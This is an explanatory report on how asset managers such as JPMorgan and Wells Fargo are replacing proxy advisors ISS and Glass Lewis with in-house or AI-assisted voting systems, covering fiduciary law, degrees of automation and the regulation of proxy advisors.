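# AI systems that vote shares for institutional investors and replace proxy advisors

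## How institutional investors vote and what proxy advisors do

Shareholders of a listed company vote at least once a year on ballot items such as who sits on the board, what executives earn and whether to merge with another company. Few attend the meeting, and most vote by proxy, sending instructions beforehand. At large companies, most votes come from institutional investors: pension funds, mutual funds and the asset managers that run money for both. A large manager holds shares in thousands of companies, most of which hold their meetings within the same few months, so managers have long hired proxy advisors, which sell research on ballot items, voting recommendations and often the software that casts the votes. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

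In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using proxy advisors and turned to an in-house AI tool. *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) describes it as the first major investment firm to do so. Whether software can do proxy advisors' work depends on what that work involves, who is legally responsible for it, and how much of it was already automated.

### Who holds the vote

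When a worker pays into a retirement plan, the plan owns company shares or units in a fund that owns them. The plan's trustees hire an asset manager to pick the investments. If the manager buys shares in a carmaker, the ballot for the carmaker's annual meeting goes to the manager, and the worker never sees it.

Investment managers usually vote their clients' shares because the authority to vote comes with the power to invest. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), observed in *Proxy Voting by Investment Advisers* (2003) that in most cases clients give their managers this authority. At the time, managers registered with the SEC had discretion over $19 trillion. Even if a contract doesn't mention voting, the SEC treats the vote as part of any general discretion the client has given the manager.

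Private-sector pension plans, which fall under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), have a stricter default. The Department of Labor's *Interpretive Bulletins Relating to the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974* (1994) interprets the law to mean that once a plan gives a manager power over its assets, only the manager may vote those shares, unless the plan kept that right for itself. The manager keeps the right to vote even if a clause excuses it from voting, and the right returns to the trustee only if a clause forbids the manager to vote.

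Pooled funds complicate voting because one block of shares belongs to many clients, who may want different things. The US Department of Labor has said that the manager can either split the vote in proportion to each plan's stake or require plans to accept a single voting policy before joining the fund. Some managers have since introduced pass-through voting, which lets a fund's investors choose the policy for their part of the shares.

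### One pay vote from filing to record

Most large US companies hold a yearly vote on executive pay, known as say on pay. The company first files a proxy statement, a long document that describes each ballot item and explains what the top executives received and why.

Analysts at the proxy advisor then collect the figures for salary, share awards, performance targets and shareholder returns, and compare them with those of similar companies. They apply the advisor's own standard guideline, called its house policy, and recommend a vote for or against. House policies change every year. ISS published its US updates for 2026 on November 25, 2025, and applied them to meetings from February 1, according to DLA Piper's *ISS and Glass Lewis release benchmark policy updates for 2026* (2025).

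The asset manager receives the recommendation but has its own voting guideline. Suppose the guideline opposes any plan that pays out share awards regardless of performance, and this company's plan does so in part. Someone on the manager's stewardship team (the staff who vote the shares and talk to boards) may read the filing, perhaps call the company, and decide how to vote. A smaller firm may have no one to do this and simply vote as recommended.

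The manager enters its instruction on a voting platform, which passes it through the banks and brokers that hold the shares to whoever counts the votes. The company reports the totals within days. Mutual funds must also publish their full voting record each year in a filing called Form N-PX. For other client accounts, a 2003 SEC rule required only that managers tell each client how to find out how the manager voted, because a public record could reveal what those clients own. A 2022 SEC rule made an exception for say-on-pay votes. Managers large enough to have to report their shareholdings to the SEC must now publish those votes each year on Form N-PX, with the first filings due in August 2024.

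### What the result can force a board to do

Say-on-pay votes are advisory, so the board may keep a pay plan unchanged after shareholders reject it. Most shareholder proposals are also advisory, even when they win a majority.

Other votes are binding. A merger or a change to the company's charter generally needs shareholder approval, but the board has to propose it first, so shareholders can block it but not initiate it. Stock exchange rules require a vote on most plans that pay staff in shares. Shareholders can usually amend the bylaws on their own. In a contested election, where an activist investor puts up candidates against the company's, the candidates with the most votes win the seats. Shareholders have less power in uncontested elections. Under the traditional rule, a single vote in favor is enough to elect a director, and at companies with a majority standard, a director who loses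 typically offers a resignation that the board may decline.

Shareholders can vote to replace a company's directors, but they cannot use their votes to make business decisions, such as closing a factory or canceling a product.

Large shareholders therefore exert much of their power before any vote, because boards settle with activists based on a guess about how those shareholders would vote. Among US companies worth at least $250 million, only one board contest had reached a vote by June 1, 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026). The activist's sole nominee won that contest, at the grocery chain Ingles Markets. Six other contests ended in settlements, and the activist got at least one seat in five of them. Anything that changes how large shareholders decide, including software, affects settlement talks as well as votes.

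### What ISS and Glass Lewis sell, and who owns them

ISS began in 1985 and first served public pension funds. Glass Lewis entered the market in 2003. According to Lux and colleagues, ISS has over 3,000 clients and Glass Lewis has about 1,300. Most estimates of their combined share of the US market are 90 percent or slightly higher. According to A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026), the Justice Department used the figure "more than 90%" in August 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gave the same figure but qualified it with "reportedly". An older estimate, in the Mercatus Center's *How Proxy Advisory Services Became So Powerful*, was 97 percent.

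Under one contract, clients buy research and the data behind it, recommendations based on the advisor's house policy, custom policies, and voting software. A custom policy is a client's own set of rules, which the advisor's staff and systems apply to every ballot. ISS ran about 480 of these in 2025. ISS also sells what it calls end-to-end voting, which takes a client from the arrival of the ballot to the report on how it voted.

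An investor can be a client of ISS without following its recommendations, and a manager that stops using them may still need ISS's systems for processing votes. Selling recommendations and systems together also protects the two firms from competitors. *Corporate Shareholder Meetings*, a 2007 report by GAO, the audit arm of Congress, found that a newcomer could get most of the raw information from public filings but had to offer comprehensive coverage and sophisticated systems to compete. A language model, an AI system that reads documents and writes answers, greatly lowers the cost of coverage but does less to lower the cost of the systems.

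Glass Lewis will replace its single house policy with four "perspectives" in September 2027, according to Meridian Compensation Partners' *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026). Clients will choose among the four, which range from a flexible one that gives leeway to companies with strong returns to one that puts the most weight on sustainability risks. Glass Lewis originally planned to switch eight months earlier.

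Both firms belong to larger owners. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse bought 81 percent of ISS in February 2021. In its announcement, Deutsche Börse (2021) promised that ISS would keep full editorial independence and publish no research on its new parent. It later agreed to buy out the remaining outside investor, General Atlantic, for €1.1 billion, and expected the buyout to take effect at the end of March 2026. Glass Lewis belongs to the Canadian private equity firm Peloton Capital Management and the financier Stephen Smith, who bought it from two Canadian pension investors in 2021. Its ownership may be changing. *Glass Lewis und Clarity AI schließen sich zusammen* (2026), a September release, announced that the firm is joining with Clarity AI, a sustainability data company.

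### How voting became a fiduciary task

During the hostile takeovers of the late 1980s, shareholder votes, once a formality, could decide who owned a company. According to *Proxy Voting by ERISA Fiduciaries* (2020), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, chief executives began to send letters about these votes, and the Labor Department responded with guidance. The Department gave this guidance in a letter of February 23, 1988 to the chairman of the retirement board at Avon Products, the cosmetics company. In the "Avon Letter", it stated that managing shares includes voting them. This brought voting under fiduciary duty, the legal duty of a person who manages other people's money to act with care and in their interest.

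It followed that a manager that delegates the vote or follows another party's directions keeps its own responsibility. The plan that hired the manager also has to monitor the votes, so the manager has to keep accurate records of them. In a second letter, sent to Robert Monks of ISS in 1990, the Department added that the plan must be able to review what the manager did in individual cases as well as its general procedure.

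The SEC extended similar duties to investment managers generally in 2003. Its rule requires a manager that votes clients' shares to adopt written policies designed to serve the clients' best interest, describe those policies to clients, and tell them how to find out how it voted. The SEC worried mainly about the manager's own conflicts of interest. A firm that runs a company's pension plan, or lends to the company, may not want to vote against that company's chief executive. The SEC accepted that a manager could show, among other ways, that a conflict had not driven a vote by applying a predetermined policy that left it little discretion, or by following an independent third party's recommendations under such a policy.

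In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, a speech he gave as head of the SEC's investment management division, Daly (2026) conceded that the agency's past actions may have led managers to treat proxy advisors' services as a de facto safe harbor. SEC staff had also issued letters, since withdrawn, indicating that managers could avoid their own conflicts of interest by outsourcing votes. According to Daly, managers then began outsourcing ordinary votes where they had no conflict, while adopting the mottos "votes have value" and "we will vote all proxies".

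The 2003 rule did not require managers to vote every proxy. The SEC wrote that a manager might rightly abstain when the cost of voting exceeded the likely benefit to the client. *Investment Advisers* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, reports that Daly cited this passage when he urged managers to reconsider, and that he named quantitative managers among those who might vote less.

Observers disagree about how much of the industry's growth came from regulation. The Mercatus Center attributes a large part of the advisors' business to demand from regulatory requirements. But ISS opened three years before the Avon Letter, and cost would have pushed managers toward advisors anyway. Managers with lean budgets could not afford their own analysis of thousands of meetings, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site. The law gave managers a reason to vote on nearly everything and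 to document their votes. Shared research was the cheap way to do that, and AI may now be cheaper.

### Two complaints, and the advisors' answers

ISS sells consulting to the same companies whose ballots it advises investors on. Critics say a company might feel it has to buy the consulting to get a favorable recommendation. ISS says it addresses this conflict through disclosure and by keeping the two services separate. In 2007 it told congressional auditors that they used separate staff in separate buildings, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Finds no Conflicts Among Proxy Advisory Firms*.

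Lux and colleagues do not think this is enough. They cite the chip equipment maker Axcelis, which complained that ISS opposed its share plan shortly before the annual meeting and then offered to help it model alternatives. This is the company's own account, and it is better evidence of a conflict of interest than of a biased recommendation. Their statistical evidence is a 2016 paper by the economist Tao Li, who found that ISS became tougher on its likely corporate clients, relative to other firms, once Glass Lewis began to cover the same companies. Lux and colleagues infer that ISS had been lenient for commercial reasons. The finding supports this, but ISS keeps its client list private, so Li treated the largest companies as the likely clients. Some of the change could reflect how ISS treats large companies once it has a competitor, whether or not they are clients.

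Glass Lewis has presented itself as the firm without this problem. Peloton Capital Management's *Glass Lewis Completes Its Acquisition of Esgaia* describes Glass Lewis as also helping companies understand and implement good governance practice, so the contrast is now weaker.

An in-house voting tool removes the proxy advisor's conflict of interest but not the manager's. A bank that stops using outside recommendations also loses one way, accepted by the SEC in 2003, to show that its lending or pension business did not influence a vote.

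The other complaint is that a proxy advisor applies one house policy to every company, on behalf of clients who disagree with each other. In 2024 the medical device maker AtriCure asked its shareholders to shield its officers from some lawsuits, as a change in Delaware law allowed. Glass Lewis recommended voting against the proposal, while ISS recommended voting for it. Both positions were defensible, and critics object that a client on either firm's house policy got that firm's answer to an open question.

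The advisors reply that clients don't have to follow their recommendations. The advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform (2025) stresses this in their defense, and clients can also write custom policies. Meridian Compensation Partners notes that Glass Lewis clients already vote through such policies, so Lux and colleagues overstate the case when they describe the firm as having pushed all of its roughly 1,300 clients through one view. Glass Lewis's four new perspectives may also change less than promised. Meridian expects them to have much the same rules on governance and pay and to differ mainly on environmental and social questions, so all four reports could well make the same recommendation on a pay vote.

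Regulators and several states have taken up both complaints, and the advisors are fighting them in court.

### Four degrees of automation

"AI votes the shares" can describe very different arrangements. On the pay vote above, software could do any of the following:

1. Extract data. The software reads the proxy statement and fills in the pay figures and award terms, and a person takes it from there. Broadridge, which distributes and processes proxy votes, told Lux and colleagues that its AI platform does this with 95 percent accuracy before human review. That is the company's own number, and if it counts single data points, one in twenty would be wrong without a check.
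2. Recommend a vote. The software applies a guideline to the data and proposes "against", with reasons. Nothing happens until a person agrees.
3. Set a default that a person may override. The platform fills in the vote and casts it at the deadline unless someone steps in. This is default voting, which critics call robo-voting.
4. Cast the vote without review. No person looks at the item before the vote goes out, and none is expected to.

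Unlike a recommendation, which someone must approve, a default vote is cast unless someone objects. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell default voting from voting without review. If a stewardship team has the right to override 20,000 votes but only has time to open 200, the other 19,800 are cast unreviewed, regardless of how they are labelled in the procedure manual. The useful facts about any voting system are how many items a person opened and how often that person changed the vote.

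A manager can also mix the degrees, with the approval of an auditor left to the software and a merger kept for people.

Default voting does not require AI when a guideline is numerical. For example, ordinary software can vote against any director who missed more than a quarter of the board's meetings. But it cannot judge whether a pay plan is "excessive" or a company's explanation "adequate", and guidelines are full of such words. Until recently, an analyst at the manager or the proxy advisor had to read the filing and decide. Language models can now produce an answer in these cases, so default voting can cover ballot items that used to need an analyst. This also brings back discretion, which the SEC argued in 2003 was very limited under predetermined policies.

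## What asset managers and proxy advisors have put into use

JPMorgan's in-house voting tool is the best-documented system now in use, because the bank publishes the rules its staff follow when they vote. Other managers and the proxy advisors have disclosed less about their software. For most systems, outsiders can't tell how many ballot items a person reads before the vote is cast.

### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

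The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the story on January 7, 2026, from an internal JPMorgan memo. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* quotes the memo's description of Proxy IQ as "an AI-powered tool" that "aggregates and analyzes proprietary data" from more than 3,000 annual meetings. The tool covers only US companies and runs on Spectrum, JPMorgan's investment platform.

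JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using proxy advisors' advice before it adopted its AI tool, Proxy IQ. Chief executive Jamie Dimon said in the spring of 2025 that the arm had banned the advisors' research and recommendations but still voted through their systems, according to American Banker's *JPMorgan drops proxy advisory firms in favor of AI platform*. The arm added seven people to its stewardship team that year and ended the year with 31 members on the team, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). In her *Letter to Shareholders* (2026), Mary Callahan Erdoes, who runs JPMorgan's asset and wealth management business, wrote that the switch to Proxy IQ began in the first quarter of 2026 and was complete on April 1.

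Erdoes repeats the memo's claim that JPMorgan is the first major asset manager to drop proxy advisors for US votes. Her footnote credits the *Journal*, but the *Journal* was reporting JPMorgan's own belief, so JPMorgan is the only source for the claim.

Dimon had attacked the advisors for years. At a conference in March 2025 he said ISS and Glass Lewis "should be gone and dead", and complained that their data was wrong and that they didn't have to correct it. In his 2024 letter to shareholders he called it "lazy and wrong" to argue that reviewing so many proposals costs too much. He also has a personal stake. In 2022 JPMorgan's shareholders rejected the pay of Dimon and other executives, as both advisors had recommended, but the executives received it anyway because the vote was advisory. Both firms have supported a proposal to split the roles of chairman and chief executive, both of which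 Dimon holds. The proposal won between 37 and 48 percent of the vote over four years. He could still be right about the data, but American Banker reports no error rate to support his complaint, and Erdoes gives none for Proxy IQ.

### Whether the tool informs a vote or decides it

Accounts of the same announcement differ widely on how much Proxy IQ automates. The Daily Upside describes it as a source of data that portfolio managers use to guide their votes. The *Journal* reported that the AI will also give portfolio managers recommendations, in a passage Romanek quotes in *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* on the law firm Cooley's governance blog. ESG Today, whose writer saw the memo, reports in *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* that the tool covers every aspect of the US voting process. Bloomberg's report, carried in The Business Times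 as *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*, describes AI as only assisting with votes.

Law firms also disagreed about the role of AI in JPMorgan's voting. Paul, Weiss told clients that JPMorgan would rely on AI tools to research companies "and make voting decisions". The article on Mondaq describes JPMorgan's stewardship team as making the decisions, with AI assisting. Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026) stays close to the memo and mentions only gathering and analyzing data.

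The boldest claim came from Torrenzano (2026), a communications consultant, who wrote in the *Fortune* article *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* that JPMorgan would "rely solely" on its Proxy IQ platform, and warned that the bank may be making itself a new gatekeeper in place of the old ones. The comparison with ISS is strained because ISS has thousands of clients, while a mistake in Proxy IQ would affect only JPMorgan's votes.

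The passages that reporters quoted from the memo describe software that provides data and analysis. The claim that it also makes recommendations comes from the *Journal*'s paraphrase, which is probably reliable because its reporters had the memo. None of the quoted passages support the claim that the software decides how to vote.

JPMorgan's own rules are better evidence than any of these accounts. Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), dated April, each region has a proxy administrator, an employee who runs the voting with the stewardship team and the portfolio managers. Some guidelines, which JPMorgan calls prescribed, fix the vote in advance. JPMorgan decides other items case by case, including executive pay, environmental and social proposals, mergers and contested elections.

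A say-on-pay vote starts with the administrator, who judges whether JPMorgan's experience with similar votes is enough to settle it. If not, the administrator sends research to the portfolio managers who hold the shares and asks them to decide. Each team may vote its own clients' shares as it thinks best, even if other teams disagree. The administrator can refer a hard case to a committee of senior staff from the investment, legal, compliance and risk departments.

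JPMorgan's description of this process mentions neither Proxy IQ nor AI, but the tool is probably used in the research. For US companies, JPMorgan's decision-makers may review only the firm's own research, and Proxy IQ presumably supplies much of it. That would give the tool more influence than its modest description suggests. A portfolio manager used to be able to compare the in-house view with a report from ISS or Glass Lewis. Now, if Proxy IQ misreads the performance condition on a share award, someone at JPMorgan has to check the proxy statement to catch the mistake.

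Prescribed guidelines work much like default voting, because following one takes none of the effort needed to override it. An employee who wants to depart from a guideline has to give reasons. The administrator reviews them and may refer the request to the committee. The administrator also has to keep records of each override, including, in some regions, a formal statement that the vote is free of conflicts of interest.

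Most items probably go that way. BlackRock, the largest asset manager, votes on about nine items per meeting. At that rate, 3,000 US meetings would produce roughly 28,000 items, or about 900 for each member of JPMorgan's stewardship team. The team also covers the rest of the world, and it worked with the investment teams on more than 1,300 discussions with companies in 2025. Over 1,000 investment professionals help with voting, but it is a small part of their job. Since JPMorgan records every override, it could publish how often its staff changed a prescribed vote.

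### What JPMorgan still leaves to outside firms

In the memo, JPMorgan claimed to have ended "any reliance" on external proxy advisors in US voting. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan had earlier stopped using the advisors' recommendations, and that the January step also ended its use of their vote management services. According to the April guidelines, however, outside firms, which JPMorgan calls independent voting services, still administer its voting instructions for all companies, including American ones.

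In some cases these services also choose the vote. JPMorgan gives them full authority to vote the shares in its Tax-Smart Index strategies, and they may also vote shares it holds only in certain other index-tracking portfolios. They vote its clients' holdings in other firms' US mutual funds and exchange-traded funds as well. JPMorgan doesn't name the services in its description of the process, so ISS or Glass Lewis could be among them. The memo's claim is easiest to defend if it refers to research and recommendations on the votes JPMorgan decides itself.

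JPMorgan can also still have an outside firm decide a vote when it has a conflict of interest. The bank advises companies on mergers and helps them fight off activists, while its asset management arm votes on the same mergers and contests. When these conflict, the arm can follow a prescribed guideline, keep conflicted staff away from the vote, or delegate the vote to an independent third party that makes its own decision. JPMorgan therefore keeps the protection that the SEC accepted in 2003, even though it has given up proxy advisors' recommendations on ordinary votes. For that protection it still needs an outside firm with its own voting policy, and most such firms are proxy advisors.

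Outside the US, JPMorgan's staff may still read third-party research before they vote. Companies there publish in many languages and under many disclosure rules, so replacing a proxy advisor would take far more work than in one market.

### How much money stands behind the votes

Reports of JPMorgan's move put the assets involved at anywhere from $4 trillion to more than $7 trillion. The stewardship report shows that these figures come from different measures. At the end of 2025, the asset and wealth management business had $7.3 trillion in client assets, of which it managed $4.9 trillion. The larger total includes money it holds for clients without investing it. J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the part that runs funds and institutional portfolios, managed $4.3 trillion. The *Journal* and Torrenzano used the largest figure, ESG Today wrote "over $4.5 trillion", and American Banker and Paul,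 Weiss gave about $4 trillion.

None of these totals measures the shares that Proxy IQ helps to vote. Bonds and cash carry no votes, and JPMorgan had more than $1.5 trillion in cash-like investments. The stewardship report lists about $1.3 trillion in equities across all countries, although mixed portfolios also hold some shares. The US shares that JPMorgan votes are worth much less than the "more than $7 trillion in client assets" that Erdoes gives as the scale of its voting decisions, which is the size of the business.

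### Wells Fargo and Broadridge

Three weeks after JPMorgan's announcement, Wells Fargo's wealth and investment management division also dropped ISS. Reuters' *Wells Fargo's Wealth- And Investment-Management Division Severed Ties To Institutional Shareholder Services* (January 28, 2026), citing the *Journal*, said the division would make its voting decisions with a new internal system supported by Broadridge. According to Private Banker International, the system was already in use for the 2026 season. Darrell Cronk, the division's chief investment officer, said it let the bank take "more direct responsibility" for its approach to voting.

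There is little evidence that Wells Fargo's voting system uses AI, though press coverage tends to treat it as the second case of AI replacing a proxy advisor. ESG Today's *Wells Fargo Launches In-House Voting System to Cut Reliance on Proxy Advisors* describes Broadridge's part as administration and vote processing. Parameter, a stock news site and a weaker source, adds that the platform has a "custom policy engine", which doesn't require AI. Broadridge does sell AI that reads company filings, and Wells Fargo may use it. If so, the voting guideline and the people who handle items it doesn't settle would matter more than the software, but the role of those people is undisclosed.

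Romanek points out in *Second Institutional Investor Stops Using Proxy Advisors* that the change does not cover Wells Fargo's mutual funds, which a separate firm, Allspring Global Investments, manages and votes. The change also probably covers only part of the division's $2.5 trillion in client assets, because the division offers brokerage and lending as well as investment management, and people with brokerage accounts usually vote their own shares.

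To handle voting at scale, JPMorgan built a tool on its own platform with its own research. Wells Fargo took its voting decisions in-house but rents the software from Broadridge, so it now depends on Broadridge instead of ISS. Renting is more realistic for a manager without JPMorgan's technology budget, but several managers could end up using the same software while describing their voting as independent.

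### Managers that kept outside research or have disclosed little

BlackRock votes far more often than JPMorgan's US operation. On its website, BlackRock reports voting on 154,000 proposals at 16,500 meetings in 2025 for its index portfolios alone. Under its 2026 guidelines, proxy advisors' research still informs its analysis but does not determine its votes, according to IR Impact's *A material focus* (2026). BlackRock also credits ISS as one of two sources for its voting statistics.

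In its main change of 2025, BlackRock announced that it would split its stewardship work between two teams, one for index portfolios and one for active portfolios, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (2026) recounts. The two teams can vote the same company's shares differently, as JPMorgan's portfolio managers can. BlackRock has not disclosed how much of either team's work AI does.

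Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, faces a similar volume. In the first half of 2025 it voted on 87,399 proposals at 7,936 meetings, according to its *Our voting* (2025). Five days before each meeting, it publishes how it intends to vote. This gives companies and other shareholders time to point out errors while the vote can still change, whether a person or a program drafted it. The figures don't show how the fund divides the work between its staff and its software.

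Accounts of JPMorgan's and Wells Fargo's moves do not name Vanguard, State Street or any of the large pension funds as having switched to AI voting. Glass Lewis has said that "a few" of the largest managers are building or deploying their own AI voting tools, but it did not name them, so there may be cases that outsiders can't yet identify. The January post on the Harvard forum described AI in proxy voting as in its "nascent stages" and predicted that more investors would build their own models. Bryan McGannon of US SIF, a sustainable investing association, told The Daily Upside to expect the same from big managers that can afford it. He added that AI could make it easier for new firms to enter the advisory business.

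Some of what looks like AI adoption consists of changes that did not require AI. By the end of 2025, JPMorgan had stopped taking outside recommendations and hired more analysts, and BlackRock had divided its team. These steps all reduced the influence of a single outside view, and they came while political pressure on proxy advisors was building toward the executive order of December 2025.

### Glass Lewis's reply

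Glass Lewis has accepted that many clients no longer want a single set of voting recommendations, and in October 2025 it announced that it would drop its house policy. *AI and the Fiduciary Test* (Brutian and Beigi, 2026), by two Glass Lewis executives, describes the replacement as a set of AI-powered perspectives fitted to each client's investment philosophy. Glass Lewis has since settled on four perspectives, which is less ambitious, though custom policies can make up the difference.

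Glass Lewis also completed a merger on September 23, 2026, with Clarity AI, which sells AI analysis and sustainability data. The companies disclosed no financial terms (Dina, 2026, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*). The combined firm has more than 900 staff in 20 offices and will run its AI, data and sustainability work from Madrid. It plans a single platform for investment analysis, governance research, talks with companies and voting, which many investors now handle in separate systems.

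The merger takes Glass Lewis in a different direction from the one its American critics want. Most of Clarity AI's clients are in Europe, where the companies say investors hold over 80 percent of the world's sustainable fund assets. Sustainability research that could lead a US manager to leave Glass Lewis may attract European managers. Combining data and voting in one product also makes it harder for clients to leave, because they would have to replace both.

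Glass Lewis already sells some AI research. Its Climate Intelligence product, launched in April 2026, assesses what companies have planned and done about the shift away from fossil fuels. Analysts can see the evidence the system used and override its findings. Clients can use the results when they vote, but the product does not vote or produce a full set of recommendations. Brutian and Beigi call it the most concrete current example of their approach, which implies that the rest of the research is at an earlier stage.

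According to the article on Mondaq, Glass Lewis called competitors' platforms that rely entirely on AI unproven and said they could not support decisions that need "global scale and nuanced analysis". It expects the industry to settle on a mixture of analysts and AI.

### *AI and the Fiduciary Test*

Brutian and Beigi wrote their paper as a guide for asset managers choosing an AI voting system. It is also a sales document. Glass Lewis sells the kind of system that the guide recommends, and its authors say that the firm can answer all of the guide's questions. The questions are still useful to a buyer:

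1. What governs the data? The buyer should ask who defined each data point and how the system treats terms that differ between countries. An "independent" director, for example, does not mean the same thing in Britain, Japan and the US.
2. What does the human do? The provider should be able to say when an analyst steps in on a particular vote, what evidence the analyst checks, and what happens when the analyst disagrees with the AI.
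3. What does "investment-grade" data mean? Brutian and Beigi want data that is accurate, consistent, complete, traceable to its source, valid in its format and available in time for the vote.
4. What did the designers build the AI to handle? A system designed for US filings may carry American assumptions into other markets.
5. Who is accountable when the system reaches its limits? There should be a set path for sending unusual cases to a named person with the right expertise.

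JPMorgan's published guidelines answer the last question fairly well, because they assign unusual votes to particular people and require records of the important decisions. On the second question, they explain who decides but not what the AI contributes. They contain little about the quality of Proxy IQ's data.

The paper mainly contrasts two designs. In an "AI-first pipeline", software gathers the data and produces the recommendation, and people check the results at the end. In an "expertise-governed architecture", governance specialists first write the rules on what evidence counts and what the AI may conclude, and analysts then intervene at set points. Brutian and Beigi favor the second design, which is Glass Lewis's own. They argue that reviewers with thousands of ballots and little time tend to accept whatever the AI proposes, which is known as automation bias.

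Brutian and Beigi are right about the danger, but their own design is also exposed to it. An analyst cannot tell from rules written in January whether the AI applied them correctly to one company in April. Someone still has to check, and Glass Lewis requires analyst approval only for "high-stakes" findings. For the rest, analysts monitor the flow of results for anomalies. An error that looks ordinary could pass through either design. Brutian and Beigi also acknowledge that real systems often combine the two designs, so a buyer may learn little from a system's label.

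One example meant to show what expertise adds is a medical device company whose board wanted to sell it to a larger firm. Investors with more than a third of the shares opposed the deal. Facing defeat, the board postponed the vote and held a "go-shop", a period in which a company with an agreed buyer looks for better offers. The board contacted 21 parties and signed confidentiality agreements with two, but received no competing bid. It then presented a price about 10 percent higher as the best available.

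Glass Lewis recommended against the sale because of the terms of the search. The company had to give the original buyer a full copy of any rival proposal within one business day of the end of the search, and the buyer then had four days to respond. Rivals would know that the original buyer would see their offers, so they had little reason to spend money preparing them. Brutian and Beigi conclude that an AI extraction pipeline could not have identified this problem, because doing so requires knowledge of how bidders behave.

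The case is a good example of why formal compliance is not enough, but it is weak evidence about AI. The terms that mattered were specific and written down, and bidding incentives are a standard subject in finance. A language model might therefore spot the problem, especially if a client's guideline required it to check whether rivals could compete on equal terms. Brutian and Beigi don't report testing one on the case. They chose an example in which their firm's analysts did well, and don't report how many times analysts missed something.

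The paper gives no error rates for Glass Lewis's AI either. It calls accuracy rates "an incomplete answer", since a client may have to explain the reasoning behind a vote as well as its result. That is fair, but a buyer needs both the accuracy rates and the reasoning. Much of the paper also describes unfinished work. Glass Lewis's systems "are being built" to follow expert rules, and the firm "is building towards" its standard for data. Comparing what the paper describes with Proxy IQ would mean comparing a plan with a system already in use.

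One of the paper's legal arguments is out of date. Brutian and Beigi expected the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems to apply from August 2026. In July the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### ISS

An ISS spokesperson declined to comment on JPMorgan's decision. Without mentioning AI, the spokesperson told reporters that ISS was proud of its "four-decade record" and would continue to provide research, recommendations and voting services in 2026.

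ISS has less reason than Glass Lewis to announce a new kind of product. It already sells custom policies and end-to-end voting, and AI could do more of the reading behind both without clients noticing a change. In its reply to JPMorgan, ISS did not disclose its AI strategy or what share of its research language models now produce. A manager that keeps ISS for its human analysts should ask the second of Glass Lewis's questions.

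### The cases by degree of automation

The table classifies each case by the four degrees of automation. "Undisclosed" means that the public accounts discussed above do not give the information. In those accounts, none of the organizations claims to let AI cast votes without review, but none reports how many items its staff opened or how often they changed the proposed vote.

| Case | Extracts data | Recommends a vote | Sets a default that people may override | Casts votes without review |
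|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, US votes it decides itself | Yes, with AI | Yes, with AI, according to the *Wall Street Journal* | Prescribed guidelines fix some votes; AI's part undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| JPMorgan, votes it delegates | Outside service; use of AI undisclosed | Outside service; use of AI undisclosed | Undisclosed | Outside service makes the decision; its level of review is undisclosed |
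| Wells Fargo's wealth division | Broadridge supplies the platform; use of AI undisclosed | Undisclosed | Possible with a policy engine; actual use undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| BlackRock | Uses outside research; use of AI undisclosed | Outside research informs its own analysis; use of AI undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Norges Bank Investment Management | Use of AI undisclosed | Use of AI undisclosed | Undisclosed; publishes its intended votes five days ahead | Undisclosed |
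| Glass Lewis | Yes, with AI | AI drafts some assessments; AI-supported perspectives due in 2027 | Depends on the client; AI's part undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| ISS | Yes; use of AI undisclosed | Yes; use of AI undisclosed | Depends on the client; AI's part undisclosed | Undisclosed |

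## What the law and regulators say about who may decide a vote

US law holds an investment manager responsible for its votes but doesn't specify which tools the manager may use to decide them. Since mid-2025 the White House, several federal agencies and a growing number of states have made it riskier for managers to rely on proxy advisors, and a senior SEC official has recommended AI as an alternative. So far managers have received more warnings than binding rules.

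### Executive Order 14366

President Trump signed the executive order *Protecting American Investors from Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors* on December 11, 2025. In it, he accused ISS and Glass Lewis of promoting diversity and environmental agendas "even though investor returns should be the only priority".

The order does not itself change existing law, as the law firm Akin points out in *White House Executive Order Targets Proxy Advisory Firms*. It mostly tells agencies to review, consider or analyze. The SEC chairman, for example, must consider whether proxy advisors should disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest. He must also enforce existing anti-fraud rules against material misstatements in their recommendations.

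The order also directs SEC staff to examine whether a manager breaches its fiduciary duty when it hires a proxy advisor for advice on non-financial factors, such as emissions or board diversity, and follows that advice. A manager that wrote the same climate guideline itself and applied it with an in-house tool would fall outside this instruction, though it would still owe its clients the same duty. The order therefore gives managers a reason to drop their proxy advisor even if they don't plan to change how they vote.

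### *ISS v. SEC*

Five months before the order, the SEC lost its main legal basis for regulating proxy advisors. In 2019 it began to treat paid voting advice as "solicitation", the legal term for asking shareholders for their votes. Under a 2020 rule, advisors had to file their recommendations with the SEC unless they disclosed conflicts of interest, showed their advice to the company no later than to clients, and gave clients a way to learn of the company's response before the meeting. The SEC dropped the last two conditions in 2022. After ISS won in the trial court, the SEC abandoned its appeal, and the National Association of Manufacturers defended the rule alone.

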